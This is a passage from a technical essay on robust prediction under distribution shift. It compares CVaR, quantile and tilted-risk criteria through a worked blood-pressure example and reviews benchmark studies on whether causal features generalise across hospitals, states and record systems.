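Acerbi and Tasche show that CVaR is coherent. A quantile can violate subadditivity, the property that the risk of a total loss is at most the sum of the separate risks, but it has the other three properties of coherence. Suppose a hospital group uses two software tools. Each has a loss of 10 in 8% of hospitals and no loss elsewhere, and the two never fail in the same hospital. The 90% quantile of the loss is 0 for each tool but 10 for the total, because 16% of hospitals have a loss of 10. CVaR at the same level is 8 for each tool and 10 for the total, which is less than the sum of 16.

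Sub-additivity also matters for training a single predictor. Combined with homogeneity, it means that the CVaR of an average of two losses is at most the average of their CVaRs. CVaR therefore keeps the convexity of the underlying risk, which quantiles don't always do.

Suppose two drugs share one field in the patient record. In 8% of hospitals, the field contains the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure by one unit per unit of dose, and in another 8% it contains the dose of a drug that lowers blood pressure by the same amount. The other 84% use neither drug and leave the field at 0. In hospitals that use either drug, the dose is independent of salt and has variance 4. If the predictor is salt plus w times the field's value, its risk is 2 + 4(1 − w)² in the first group, 2 + 4(1 + w)² in the second, and 2 elsewhere.

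| w | Risk with the raising drug | Risk with the lowering drug | Risk elsewhere | Mean risk | 90% quantile | CVaR at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 18 | 2 | 2 | 3.28 | 2 | 14.8 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2.64 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 3.28 | 2 | 14.8 |

The 90% quantile has two minima, at w = −1 and w = 1, and is higher in between. Training by small steps will end at one of them, depending on where it starts, and the predictor will then be wrong about the drug in 8% of hospitals. CVaR has a single minimum, at w = 0. A supporter of the quantile could still prefer w = 1, because it gives the lowest possible risk in 92% of hospitals, but the criterion doesn't determine which 8% of hospitals should get the wrong predictions.

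CVaR is also less sensitive than the quantile to the exact level. For predictor B, raising α from 0.90 to 0.91 moves the quantile from 1.5 to 4, while CVaR goes from 4.60 to 4.67. Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR always changes continuously with the level. They also compare the two in samples. If a vendor keeps drawing hospitals at random from a population with B's risks, the average of the worst tenth of the sample converges to 4.60, but the sample quantile never settles and switches between 1.5 and 4, because exactly 90% of the population has a risk of 1.5 or less.

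### CVaR in the blood-pressure example

Since the risk rises with s² for any non-zero weight b, the worst tenth of hospitals are always those with s² above 3.60, and the mean of s² among them is 6.42. CVaR at level 0.9 is

2(1 − b)² + 6.42b²,

and its minimum is at b = 2/(2 + 6.42), or about 0.24. The quantile criterion gives the same weight at a level of about 97%.

| Predictor | Weight b on the cuff | Median risk | 90% quantile of risk | Mean risk in the worst tenth | Mean risk |
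|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-tuned | 0.55 | 0.71 | 1.49 | 2.34 | 0.90 |
| QRM, α = 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 1.29 | 1.64 | 1.04 |
| CVaR, α = 0.9 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 1.37 | 1.52 | 1.26 |
| Causal | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Compared with QRM at the same level, CVaR lowers the mean risk in the worst tenth of hospitals by 0.12 and raises the mean risk over all hospitals by 0.22. The weight is 0.42 at α = 0.5, 0.19 at 0.95 and 0.12 at 0.99. It tends to 0 as α approaches 1, because the log-normal distribution has no upper limit.

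CVaR can also serve as a constraint. Rockafellar argues that objectives and constraints under uncertainty can be treated alike, since a developer can always rewrite one as the other. A vendor could minimise the mean risk while keeping the mean risk in the worst tenth at or below 1.6. The solution is b = 0.33, with a mean risk of 1.07. It adds much less risk in ordinary hospitals than the CVaR minimiser, whose mean risk is 1.26, and its tail risk is only slightly higher.

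CVaR's disadvantage is that it depends on the most extreme domains. If 1% of hospitals have broken cuffs, they add ten times as much to CVaR at α = 0.9 as to the mean, because they make up a tenth of the worst tenth. If the mean of s² is infinite, so is the CVaR of every predictor that uses the cuff. The developer has to know more about the tail to use CVaR than to use the quantile criterion. *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* uses CVaR to combine risks.

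### Tilted risk

Tilting is a smoother way of moving between the average and the worst case. Li and colleagues define the tilted loss as (1/t) times the logarithm of the mean of exp(t × loss), for any t other than zero. Applied to the risks of domains, it is

T_t(f) = (1/t) · log E[exp(t·R_e(f))], with e drawn from Q.

The exponential gives more weight to the largest risks if t is positive and to the smallest if t is negative, and the logarithm returns the result to the original units. The tilted risk approaches the mean as t approaches 0, the largest risk as t goes to plus infinity, and the smallest as t goes to minus infinity. In finance, tilted risk with positive t is known as entropic risk.

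The gradient of the tilted risk is a weighted average of the gradients in the individual domains. The weight of domain i is

w_i = exp(t·R_i) / (exp(t·R_1) + … + exp(t·R_m)).

Each training step therefore computes the risks, turns them into weights and updates the parameters with the weighted gradient. The table shows the result for the three training hospitals, where s² is 0.5, 1 and 2. The predictor has b = 0.5, so its risks are 0.625, 0.75 and 1.

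| t | Tilted risk | Weight of s² = 0.5 | Weight of s² = 1 | Weight of s² = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

For small t, expanding the exponential and the logarithm to second order gives

T_t ≈ mean + (t/2) · variance.

At t = 1 the approximation and the exact value are both 0.804. At t = 10 the approximation is 0.913 and the exact value is 0.900. The penalty in the expansion is t/2 times the variance, although Li and colleagues describe it as t times the variance. A slight tilt over domains is therefore almost the same as V-REx with β = t/2.

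Like CVaR, the tilted loss with positive t can be read as a worst case. An adversary may choose any weights on the domains to maximize the average risk minus a penalty for departing from the original weights. The penalty is 1/t times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With t = 10 in the table, the adversary's weights give an average risk of 0.97 and a penalty of 0.07, so the tilted loss is 0.90. CVaR has no such penalty but puts a fixed limit on each weight.

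The parameter t is harder to interpret than α because, like β in V-REx, it depends on the units of the loss. The tilted risk therefore lacks the homogeneity property and isn't coherent. In experiments on trade-offs between groups, Li and colleagues mostly chose t by trying values from 0.1 to 200 on validation data.

Training also becomes harder as t grows. Li and colleagues prove that a positive tilt keeps a strongly convex loss strongly convex, but the curvature can rise in proportion to t, so gradient descent has to take smaller steps. Their guarantee for training on small random batches worsens exponentially with t, but they saw no such slowdown in practice and suspect that the exponential dependence comes from the method of proof.

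#### Bounds on quantiles

The tilted risk gives an upper bound on any quantile of the risk. By Markov's inequality, the share of domains with a risk of at least c is at most E[exp(t·R_e)]/exp(t·c) for every positive t. Setting this bound equal to 1 − α and solving for c gives

c = T_t(f) + (1/t) · log(1/(1 − α)).

The risk is at most c in at least a fraction α of domains. The smallest such c over all positive t is the entropic value-at-risk, which is never below CVaR at the same level. Minimising the tilted risk therefore lowers an upper bound on the quantile, but that bound may be far above the quantile. At the 90% level, the bound is 1.80 for predictor A and 7.0 for predictor B, although both have a quantile of 1.5. For B, the one hospital with a risk of 10 accounts for most of the exponential average.

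Li and colleagues use the lowest loss that any predictor can reach to derive a tighter bound, tilted value-at-risk. If that loss is 0.6, the upper bound for B falls from 7.0 to 6.2. At low levels, tilted value-at-risk can be closer to the quantile than CVaR, which can't fall below the mean. At high levels, where a cautious developer would work, CVaR can be closer, as it is for B.

#### Heavy tails

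In the blood-pressure example, the tilted risk over hospitals is

2(1 − b)² + (1/t) · log E[exp(t·b²·s²)].

If s² is log-normal, the expectation is infinite for every positive t unless b = 0, because the probability of a very large s² falls more slowly than the exponential grows. The causal predictor is therefore the only one with a finite tilted risk, which is 2, so it minimizes the tilted risk for every positive t.

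The result is different if s² has an exponential distribution with the same mean of 1.65. The expectation is then 1/(1 − 1.65·t·b²), provided that 1.65·t·b² is below 1. For the average-tuned predictor, this means that t must be below about 2. The best weight on the cuff falls gradually as t rises:

| t | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best weight b, exponential s² | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
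| Best weight b, log-normal s² | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer with a finite sample never gets an infinite value. With the three training hospitals, t = 1 gives b = 0.60. If s² is log-normal and the developer keeps adding hospitals, the estimated weight eventually moves towards 0, but very slowly. The chosen predictor then depends on the sample size as well as on t.

### Tilting over examples and over domains

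Li and colleagues usually tilt the losses of individual examples, but they also define a version with two tilts. The inner tilt, τ, combines the losses within each group, and the outer tilt, t, combines the resulting group losses. If τ = t, this is the ordinary tilted loss over all examples. As τ approaches 0, only the groups are tilted. Their formula weights groups by size, so a developer who wants every hospital to count equally has to replace those weights with equal ones.

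In the blood-pressure example, tilting over patients is a poor substitute for tilting over hospitals because it penalises the scatter of blood pressure within a hospital as well as the differences between hospitals. If prediction errors in a hospital are normal and the risk is R, the tilted squared error over its patients is −log(1 − 2tR)/(2t), which becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(2R). The causal predictor has R = 2, so its tilted loss over patients is 2.55 at t = 0.1 and infinite from t = 0.25. Its tilted risk over hospitals is 2 for every t.

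The right sign for the tilt depends on why some losses are high. Li and colleagues simulated 100 annotators labelling pictures, of whom 20 were always right and 80 chose labels at random. With t = −2 over annotators, test accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 77.7% for an earlier method, and matched that of training without the random labels. A negative tilt is suitable there because the high losses come from worthless labels. If it were applied to hospitals that will use the product, it would give less weight to the patients whom the product already serves worst.

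A developer may want to do both, for example to discount typing errors in each hospital's charts while giving more weight to hospitals with poor cuffs. This calls for a negative τ and a positive t. Li and colleagues tried a combination of tilts on data with both rare classes and noisy labels. The combination clearly outperformed the simpler baselines but did worse than a much more complicated method.

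Theoretical guarantees are more complete for negative tilts. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gap between a predictor's true average loss and its tilted loss on n training examples when t is negative. If the squared loss has a finite mean, the gap shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, provided the tilt shrinks towards zero as n grows. The paper also allows the training data to contain outliers that the test data lack, and its bound remains finite however extreme those outliers are. This isn't possible in general for ordinary averaging when the loss has no upper limit.

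In a test with 1,000 training examples and added Gaussian outliers at a ratio of 35%, ordinary logistic regression had a risk of 0.30. The best negative tilt reduced this to 0.16, and a tilt chosen by minimising the theoretical bound reduced it to 0.20. These results support tilting as protection against bad training data, but not a positive tilt as protection against bad test domains. For nonnegative losses, a negative tilt keeps exp(t × loss) between 0 and 1, but with a positive tilt it can grow without limit, which is why the log-normal example breaks down. Aminian and colleagues note that an earlier bound for entropic risk covers only bounded losses. Their own bounds depend on the number of examples, whereas a developer with data from three hospitals has too few domains.

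### The limit with few training domains

When tuned strongly enough towards the worst case, V-REx and EQRM lead to the causal predictor with only three training hospitals, but CVaR and positive tilts don't. The table gives the weight on the cuff for s² of 0.5, 1 and 2.

| Method | Mild setting | Stronger setting | Very strong setting | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR (α = 0, 0.5, 0.9) | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
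| Tilt over domains (t = 0, 1, 10) | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| V-REx (β = 10, 100, 1,000) | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0 |
| EQRM (α = 0.5, 0.9, 0.99) | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0 |

CVaR and the tilted loss both end at b = 0.50, which is the Group DRO solution and the best weight for the noisiest training hospital. CVaR reaches it at α = 2/3, because the worst third of three hospitals is a single hospital. CVaR at α = 0.9 can differ from the largest training risk only if there are more than ten hospitals, and at α = 0.99 only if there are more than 100.

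The reason is monotonicity. Under a monotone measure, a predictor that is worse in every domain the measure counts can't score better. At b = 0.5, the risks in the three hospitals are 0.625, 0.75 and 1, all well below the causal predictor's risk of 2. The variance penalty in V-REx isn't monotone, so with a large β, three risks of 2 score better than three lower but unequal ones. The normal version of EQRM, which minimises the mean risk plus z standard deviations, isn't monotone either. Rockafellar discusses the same formula as a way of setting safety margins, and counts its lack of coherence as "a major flaw". That criticism is fair for an investor who cares only about the listed outcomes, but a developer who expects domains outside the training range may accept the flaw, because only a measure that breaks monotonicity can select the causal predictor from these three risks.

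The gradients of CVaR and positive tilts give each training domain a weight of at least zero. The predictor therefore learns from a mixture of the training hospitals, and the average s² of that mixture can't exceed 2. V-REx and the normal version of EQRM avoid this limit because some of their weights can be negative.

A strong tilt sometimes produces equal risks. Li and colleagues used it to compress records of credit-card customers into fewer dimensions, and measured the loss separately for customers with more and less education. The two losses were almost identical at t = 200, while part of the gap remained at t = 10. Reducing one group's loss raised the other's, so the larger loss was smallest where the two were equal. In the blood-pressure example, the noisiest hospital has the highest risk for every non-zero b, so no non-zero b makes the risks equal.

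A developer can still use CVaR beyond the range of the training data by first fitting a distribution to the domains. A log-normal distribution fitted to the three values of s² averages 3.54 over its worst tenth, which gives b = 0.36 instead of 0.50. The extra caution comes from the assumed shape of the tail, as it does in EQRM.

### Perturbations of single inputs

The same choice between criteria arises for small changes to one input, such as noise in the pixels of a photograph. Average-case training adds random noise to each picture, and adversarial training uses the worst change within a set limit. The worst change can have a much larger effect than a typical random one. Suppose a linear model gives equal weight w to each of 10,000 pixels, and each pixel can change by up to ε. The worst change moves the output by 10,000wε. If the pixels change independently and uniformly within the limit,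 the output typically moves by about 58wε, and only about one random change in a billion moves it by more than 350wε.

Rice and colleagues (2021) interpolate between the average and worst-case loss by raising the loss to a power q, averaging it over perturbations and taking the q-th root. With q = 1 this is the average loss, and as q grows it approaches the largest loss. Robey and colleagues (2022) instead aim for a low loss under most perturbations by training with CVaR. When there are many pixels, even a strict probabilistic guarantee is far weaker than an adversarial one, so it suits random noise but not an attacker who can choose the perturbation.

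The tail is much easier to estimate here than for hospitals, because the developer chooses the distribution of the perturbations and can generate as many as computing time allows. Each new hospital requires another set of labelled records.

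## How severe are the shifts that models meet?

Whether a developer should ignore the cuff reading depends on how bad the cuffs get and how often. The blood-pressure example gives an exact threshold for this decision, which helps interpret experiments on real data.

### The break-even point

As shown earlier, a predictor with weight b on the cuff has a lower risk than the causal predictor when s² is below 4/b − 2. If the developer tunes the predictor to hospitals with s² = q, so that b = 2/(2 + q), this threshold is 2q + 2. The tuned predictor's risk minus the causal predictor's is

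b²·(s² − (2q + 2)).

If the developer tunes to the median hospital, where s² = 1, the causal predictor is better only when the error variance more than quadruples.

The difference in risk grows in proportion to the distance from the threshold, so a rarer shift can have the same effect on the average if it is more severe. Suppose most hospitals have s² = q and a fraction p have a much larger value S. The causal predictor has the lower average risk if the mean of s² exceeds 2q + 2, so p must exceed (q + 2)/(S − q). The table uses q = 1.

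| Error variance S in the bad hospitals | Share of bad hospitals above which the causal predictor has the lower average risk |
|---|---|
| 10 | 33% |
| 31 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

These shares are for a choice between the two predictors. A developer who knew p and S would choose a weight in between.

The threshold can also be written without reference to cuffs. Let N be the causal predictor's error, and suppose the developer adds b times some further quantity Z to its prediction. In the example, Z is the cuff reading minus the salt intake. The risk changes by

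b²·E[Z²] − 2b·E[Z·N].

In any domain, the best value of b is E[Z·N]/E[Z²], and a positive b makes the change negative if it is less than twice that value. So the extra feature helps as long as its best weight in the new domain is more than half the weight the developer gave it. In the example, the best weight on the cuff is 0.67 at s² = 1 and 0.33 at s² = 4. In the gene model of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, least squares adds 0.67 to the causal coefficient, and the best addition falls to 0.33 when the shift is twice the size of the batch effect in training. For larger shifts, the causal coefficient alone predicts better than the least-squares coefficient.

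The threshold also rises as the causes predict the target less well, which makes hedging less attractive. If N_Y has variance v instead of 2, the threshold is 2q + v. With v = 20, salt explains little of blood pressure, and a predictor tuned to s² = 1 remains better than the causal one until s² reaches 22.

### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested whether causal predictors do better in new domains, using 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks on tables of personal records about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark for distribution shift in tabular data. In each task, they trained on some domains and kept others for testing. For example, they tested predictions of high income in New England after training on the rest of the United States, and predictions of unemployment among people without a high-school diploma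 after training on people with more education.

They sorted the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. A feature counted as causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. The "arguably causal" set added features that plausibly affect the target, including those that the target may affect in turn. A feature was anti-causal if the target almost certainly affects it. For diabetes, education and former smoking are causal, obesity and diet are arguably causal, and high blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal. In some tasks, few features met the strict definition. Of the 7,491 features for predicting death in hospital, only 5 counted as causal and 1,445 as arguably causal.

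For each feature set, they trained tree ensembles, neural networks and other models, along with methods designed for robustness or invariance where the data allowed. They tuned each method in 50 trials, using only data from the training domains. The main results use about 42,000 trained models, and the robustness checks use another 468,000.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All features gave the highest accuracy, both in the training domains and in the new one | 16 of 16 |
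| Arguably causal features did at least as well as causal features in both | 16 of 16 |
| Models with causal features essentially predicted the more common answer for everyone | 7 of 16 |
| Accuracy fell significantly less in the new domain with all features than with causal features | 7 of 16 |
| Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain | 5 of 5 |
| Causal training methods, such as IRM and V-REx, did no better than ordinary models with arguably causal features | 8 of 8 |

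The comparisons of feature sets hold only to within error bars, so some of the 16 are ties. The last two rows cover fewer tasks because only five tasks had anti-causal features, and only eight had the two or more large enough training domains that the causal methods need.

The third row helps to explain the first. A model that gives everyone the same answer has learned almost nothing from its features, so it corresponds to a very large v in the formula above. It can also appear stable. In predicting death in hospital, the model using only causal features lost less accuracy than the one using all features, but only because the causal-feature model predicted the majority answer.

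Anti-causal features alone were no better than a constant prediction in the training domains, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Adding them to the causal predictor still improved it in all five. Similarly, at s² = 4 the cuff reading alone has a risk of 4, twice that of the causal predictor, but combining the two with a weight of 0.36 on the reading lowers the risk to about 1.3.

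Nastl and Hardt also ran a synthetic experiment similar to one by Rothenhäusler and colleagues. It supported the view that causal features predict most accurately in a new domain only if the shift is strong. They therefore accept the theory behind the minimax theorem but question whether its assumptions fit data like theirs.

They tried to find causes automatically with invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, which searches for subsets of features given which the target has the same distribution in every training domain. The method could run on six tasks, and in four of them it rejected every subset. The minimax theorem requires at least one such invariant subset. But the income task had 121,154 records for this test, enough to detect differences too small to matter for prediction, so a rejection is weak evidence about the size of the shift.

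To check their sorting, they removed one causal feature at a time and also tried 500 random feature subsets in most tasks. Some subsets did clearly better than all features only in the ASSISTments task, which is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. Each of those subsets left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. The mix of skills differs greatly between the training schools and the test schools, but the skill is almost certainly a cause of getting the answer right, so this exception doesn't support causal predictors.

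#### The size of the gap

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, repeated the comparison on TableShift tasks with the same three feature sets. The table gives the average accuracy in new domains for each set, in per cent.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (tree ensemble) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
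| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Most of the gain comes from adding the arguably causal features. Using all features instead changes accuracy by between −1.2 and +1.9 points, with the neural network, Group DRO and V-REx doing slightly worse. These are averages over five random choices of settings rather than results from tuned models, so differences of a point or less may not be reliable. They still suggest that a developer loses much more accuracy by leaving out probable causes than by leaving out features that are probably not causes. The conservative causal set is a poor substitute for the complete set of parents that the theory assumes.

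### Shifts in the causal features

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest criticism of this interpretation. It examines Nastl and Hardt's published plots of each feature's concept shift for the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and all-feature predictors. Many of the features with the largest concept shifts were labelled causal or arguably causal. These included place of birth and race in the income task, and age, two disability questions and personal income in the public health coverage task. Many of the other features had little or no concept shift.

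Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels are wrong or unrecorded variables affect both the features and the target. On this account, the full set of features performed better because it contained stable non-causal features, and the experiment did not test the theory. They add that non-causal associations can be stable. If the symptoms of an illness are the same in every hospital in a study, a predictor that ignores them discards useful information.

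The three tasks were chosen for their large gaps, so the pattern may be weaker in the other 13. The domains in the public-coverage task are themselves disability groups, so it is unsurprising that the disability questions relate differently to the target. The plots also take features one at a time, whereas the theory guarantees a stable relation only given all of the target's causal parents together. The plots therefore show that single causal features are unreliable in these tasks, but not that the causal mechanism itself changed.

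Their synthetic experiment shows when causal features do win. They generate the target as

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a set of non-causal features, b is a fixed set of weights and the noise has variance 1. The number s is 1 in training. If it is also 1 in testing, linear regression on all features wins. If it is −1, so that the association with r is reversed, regression on x alone wins.

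They tried only these two test values, but the point where the ranking changes is easy to calculate if r is independent of x and averages zero. Let V be the variance of b·r. The risk is 1 + (1 − s)²·V with all features and 1 + s²·V with x alone. At s = −1 these are 1 + 4V and 1 + V. They are equal at s = 1/2, which agrees with the general rule that a feature helps as long as it keeps more than half of its weight. So the association doesn't have to reverse for the causal predictor to win, though the cost of relying on r is much larger if it does. (As written, the equation also makes r a direct input to y, so changing s changes the mechanism of the target. It is better read as a description of an association than as a causal model.)

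### Hidden causes

Reddy and colleagues also argue that unrecorded variables are responsible, and they try to measure the effect of these variables. In their food-stamp example, each state has its own economic policies, which may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. The policies are not among the features, so policy differences between states appear as concept shift.

In one simulation, the target rises with the feature X within each domain, but a hidden variable with a different average in each domain makes the pooled data slope the other way. Linear regression on the pooled data learns the wrong direction, and IRM, V-REx and Group DRO behave similarly. Adding summary statistics of X for each domain, such as its mean and quantiles, recovers the right direction. Adding an observed effect of the hidden variable lowers the error further, so a non-causal feature can be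 useful when it carries information about a hidden cause.

Nastl and Hardt's own checks fit this explanation. They removed non-causal features one at a time, and accuracy in the new domain fell significantly when they removed the patient's state of residence in the hypertension task or the hospital in the sepsis task. Both features carry information about the population a patient comes from.

#### Measuring the shifts

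To show that such shifts occur, Reddy and colleagues estimate how much information the domain gives about the features, about the target, and about the target once the features are known. The third quantity measures concept shift. The first three columns of the table show their estimates for eight tasks.

| Task | Information about the features | Information about the target | Concept shift, as reported | Concept shift, implied by their other estimates |
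|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | 0.097 | 0.068 | 2.032 | 0.078 |
| Food stamps | 0.108 | 0.030 | 2.118 | 0.048 |
| Income | 0.147 | 0.075 | 2.059 | 0.096 |
| Public coverage | 0.222 | 0.412 | 1.945 | 0.421 |
| Unemployment | 0.114 | 0.019 | 2.010 | 0.022 |
| Diabetes | 0.022 | 0.048 | 2.132 | 0.058 |
| Hypertension | 0.037 | 0.183 | 1.883 | 0.236 |
| ASSISTments | 0.306 | 0.260 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

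The reported concept shifts cannot be correct for seven of the tasks. A yes-or-no target contains at most one bit of information, or 0.69 natural units, so the domain cannot supply 2 units about it. The last column instead gives values calculated from three other quantities that Reddy and colleagues report. Concept shift equals the information that the domain gives about the target, plus the information it gives about the features once the target is known, minus the information it gives about the features alone. This standard identity holds because the domain's total information about features and target is the same in whichever order they are counted. These estimates also contain errors, so small differences between tasks mean little.

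By this calculation, concept shift is below 0.1 in five tasks and between 0.2 and 0.5 in the other three. It is larger in the ASSISTments task, where Nastl and Hardt found their exception, than in most of the others. In all eight tasks it is close to the information that the domain carries about the target when the features are ignored. The recorded features therefore seem to explain little of why the outcome is more common in some domains than in others. Either important causes are missing, or something acts on the target directly, as eligibility rules do for food stamps. The guarantee for the causal predictor fails in both cases.

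This is consistent with hidden confounding but doesn't establish it. Reddy and colleagues treat every kind of shift occurring together as a sign of hidden confounders, but the blood-pressure model can produce the same pattern without any. If hospitals differ in both diet and cuffs, the distributions of the features, the target, the features given the target, and the target given the features all change. For some tasks, Reddy and colleagues also asked a language model to list possible hidden confounders. The candidates are plausible, but listing them isn't evidence that they have an effect.

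Reddy and colleagues recommend learning relations specific to each domain instead of a single invariant rule. In results they presented at ICLR 2026, an ordinary neural network reached 80.9% accuracy in new domains, compared with 79.6% for Group DRO and 65.5% for IRM. The hidden-confounder account also resolves part of the disagreement over causal predictors. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) had already noted that, with hidden confounders, causal and correlation-based predictors are each optimal under different shifts.

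### Benchmarks without broken correlations

A benchmark can reveal the harm of relying on unstable features only if those features become misleading in the test domain. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most benchmarks fail this condition. They look for accuracy on the line, a pattern in which models with higher accuracy in the training domains also have higher accuracy in the test domain. The pattern should disappear or reverse if models improved in training by using spurious correlations that broke in the test domain.

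The blood-pressure example shows the difference when three predictors for a training hospital with s² = 1 are tested in a hospital with slightly worse cuffs and in one with much worse cuffs.

| Weight b on the cuff | Risk in training (s² = 1) | Risk after a mild shift (s² = 2) | Risk after a severe shift (s² = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.67 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 7.33 |

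After the mild shift, the two predictors that use the cuff still do much better than the causal one. After the severe shift, the ranking is the reverse of the one in training. A benchmark with only the mild shift would make relying on the cuff look harmless.

Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features. They then audit leading datasets and find accuracy on the line in most of them. They conclude that these datasets are unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations, and recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, when building new ones. *Spawrious* (2023) similarly criticizes particular image datasets. The test images in WILDS-FMoW, for instance, are satellite images from later years and other regions than the training images, but they do not reverse the correlations in the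 training data.

The same audit also supports the opposite view. If researchers collect datasets from different places and years and seldom find a correlation that breaks, such breaks may be uncommon. Nastl and Hardt hold that supporters of causal methods bear the burden of producing real datasets where these methods succeed. Accuracy on the line cannot settle the question, because it would appear if severe shifts are rare, but also if benchmark builders tend to miss them.

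#### Failures inside an average

A shift can also be mild for a domain as a whole and severe for part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) search the test data of widely used benchmarks for subsets where models with higher accuracy in training have lower accuracy in testing. They find such subsets in benchmarks where, as usual, the two accuracies rise together overall, and some of the subsets contain more than half of the test examples. According to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, chest X-ray models that were better at diagnosis overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged heart or central chest cavity.

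A search for examples that break a pattern will find some in any noisy test set, so what these subsets contain is more informative than the fact that they exist. Patients with an enlarged heart are a recognisable group, which makes a chance result less likely. The finding affects how a developer chooses domains. If each hospital is one domain, its average risk can hide a group for whom the model's cues have stopped working. Treating each patient group in each hospital as a domain gives the risk distribution a longer tail, so every criterion that depends on the tail will favour a more cautious predictor.

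#### Artificial reversals

Researchers can create severe shifts deliberately. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) adds artificial spurious correlations to clinical data and flips them in the test domain. The domain generalization methods it tested improved significantly on ERM only when the correlation was so extreme that ERM relied on it entirely and did worse than chance in testing. Even then, these methods were far behind a model trained on data without the artificial correlation.

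So hedging helps only if the shift is severe and the developer has a method that finds the stable features. Calculations like the 2q + 2 threshold assume that the causal predictor is available. If training yields only a partly protected predictor with a higher risk than the causal one, the shift must be even larger for hedging to help.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that its method had the highest worst-domain accuracy of those compared but was only competitive on average. It also calls for more real-world datasets with worst-case behaviour.

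### Changes in how data are recorded

Severe shifts occur outside artificial experiments. Nastl and Hardt themselves point to two tasks for which earlier research suggests that causal methods are useful. One is predicting whether patients with pneumonia would die if treated outside hospital. Because hospitals treat a vulnerable group intensively, a model trained on admitted patients may learn that the group has a low death rate, and this association can reverse at home. The other, which Nestor and colleagues studied in 2019, is predicting death in hospital across a change in the clinical information system.

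A change of record system can be severe even if the patients, the doctors and the illness stay the same. Suppose one unit in the blood-pressure example is 10 millimetres of mercury, the average pressure is 120 millimetres, and a new system stores cuff readings in kilopascals. The average reading becomes 16, which is 104 too low if software still treats it as millimetres. The average-tuned predictor's risk rises from 0.71 to about 34 in a hospital with s² = 1. A predictor with a weight of only 0.16 on the cuff has a risk of about 4.8. The causal predictor's risk stays at 2.

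But the new system may also record the causes differently. Suppose it has no field for salt intake, and the software fills in the average for every patient. The causal predictor then gives everyone the same prediction, and its risk rises to 3, the full variance of blood pressure. The average-tuned predictor still uses the cuff reading, and its risk is 0.91. The minimax theorem doesn't cover this case, because the relation between true pressure and recorded salt intake has changed. Using only causes protects against changes in how the effects arise, but a new record system can alter any field.

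Developers can also often detect this type of shift. A cuff reading of 16 is impossible in the old unit, so a simple range check would stop the software before it made a prediction. Developers need a cautious predictor only when the new data look plausible, as they would with less accurate cuffs.

### From benchmarks to deployments

The tabular studies provide good evidence about one kind of shift, in which a model moves between groups of people within the same survey or database. Its non-causal features usually remain useful enough to keep, so using only the conservative causal set discards too much. This held in tasks as different as predicting voting and diabetes, and none of the causal training methods changed the result.

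There is much less evidence about other kinds of shift. Each of the 16 tasks takes all its domains from a single data source, so the tasks contain many differences between populations but few between instruments. For example, people in New England answer the same census questions, with the same codes, as people elsewhere. The blood-pressure example, however, is about instruments. Benchmarks also need labels from the test domain, so they are unlikely to include a site where record-keeping has broken down.

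Some tasks may be biased in the opposite direction, with shifts more severe than those in an ordinary deployment. The hypertension task trains on people who are not overweight and tests on people who are overweight or obese. A vendor would rarely sell software to a clinic whose patients all came from a group absent from the training data. If such splits are harsher than ordinary deployment, the success of the full feature set is more impressive.

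Even if the 16 tasks were a random sample of deployments, a substantial minority of deployments could still involve severe shifts. If the causal predictor wins in none of 16 independent draws, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of deployments where it wins is 17%. In the blood-pressure example, the causal predictor has a lower risk than the average-tuned one in nearly 5% of hospitals, and a random sample of 16 hospitals would have a 46% chance of including none of them.

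## Can the tail be learned from a limited number of domains?

A random sample of 16 hospitals has a 46% chance of including none where the causal predictor does better than the average-tuned one, so a small sample can easily miss the tail. The same calculation gives the number of domains a test needs.

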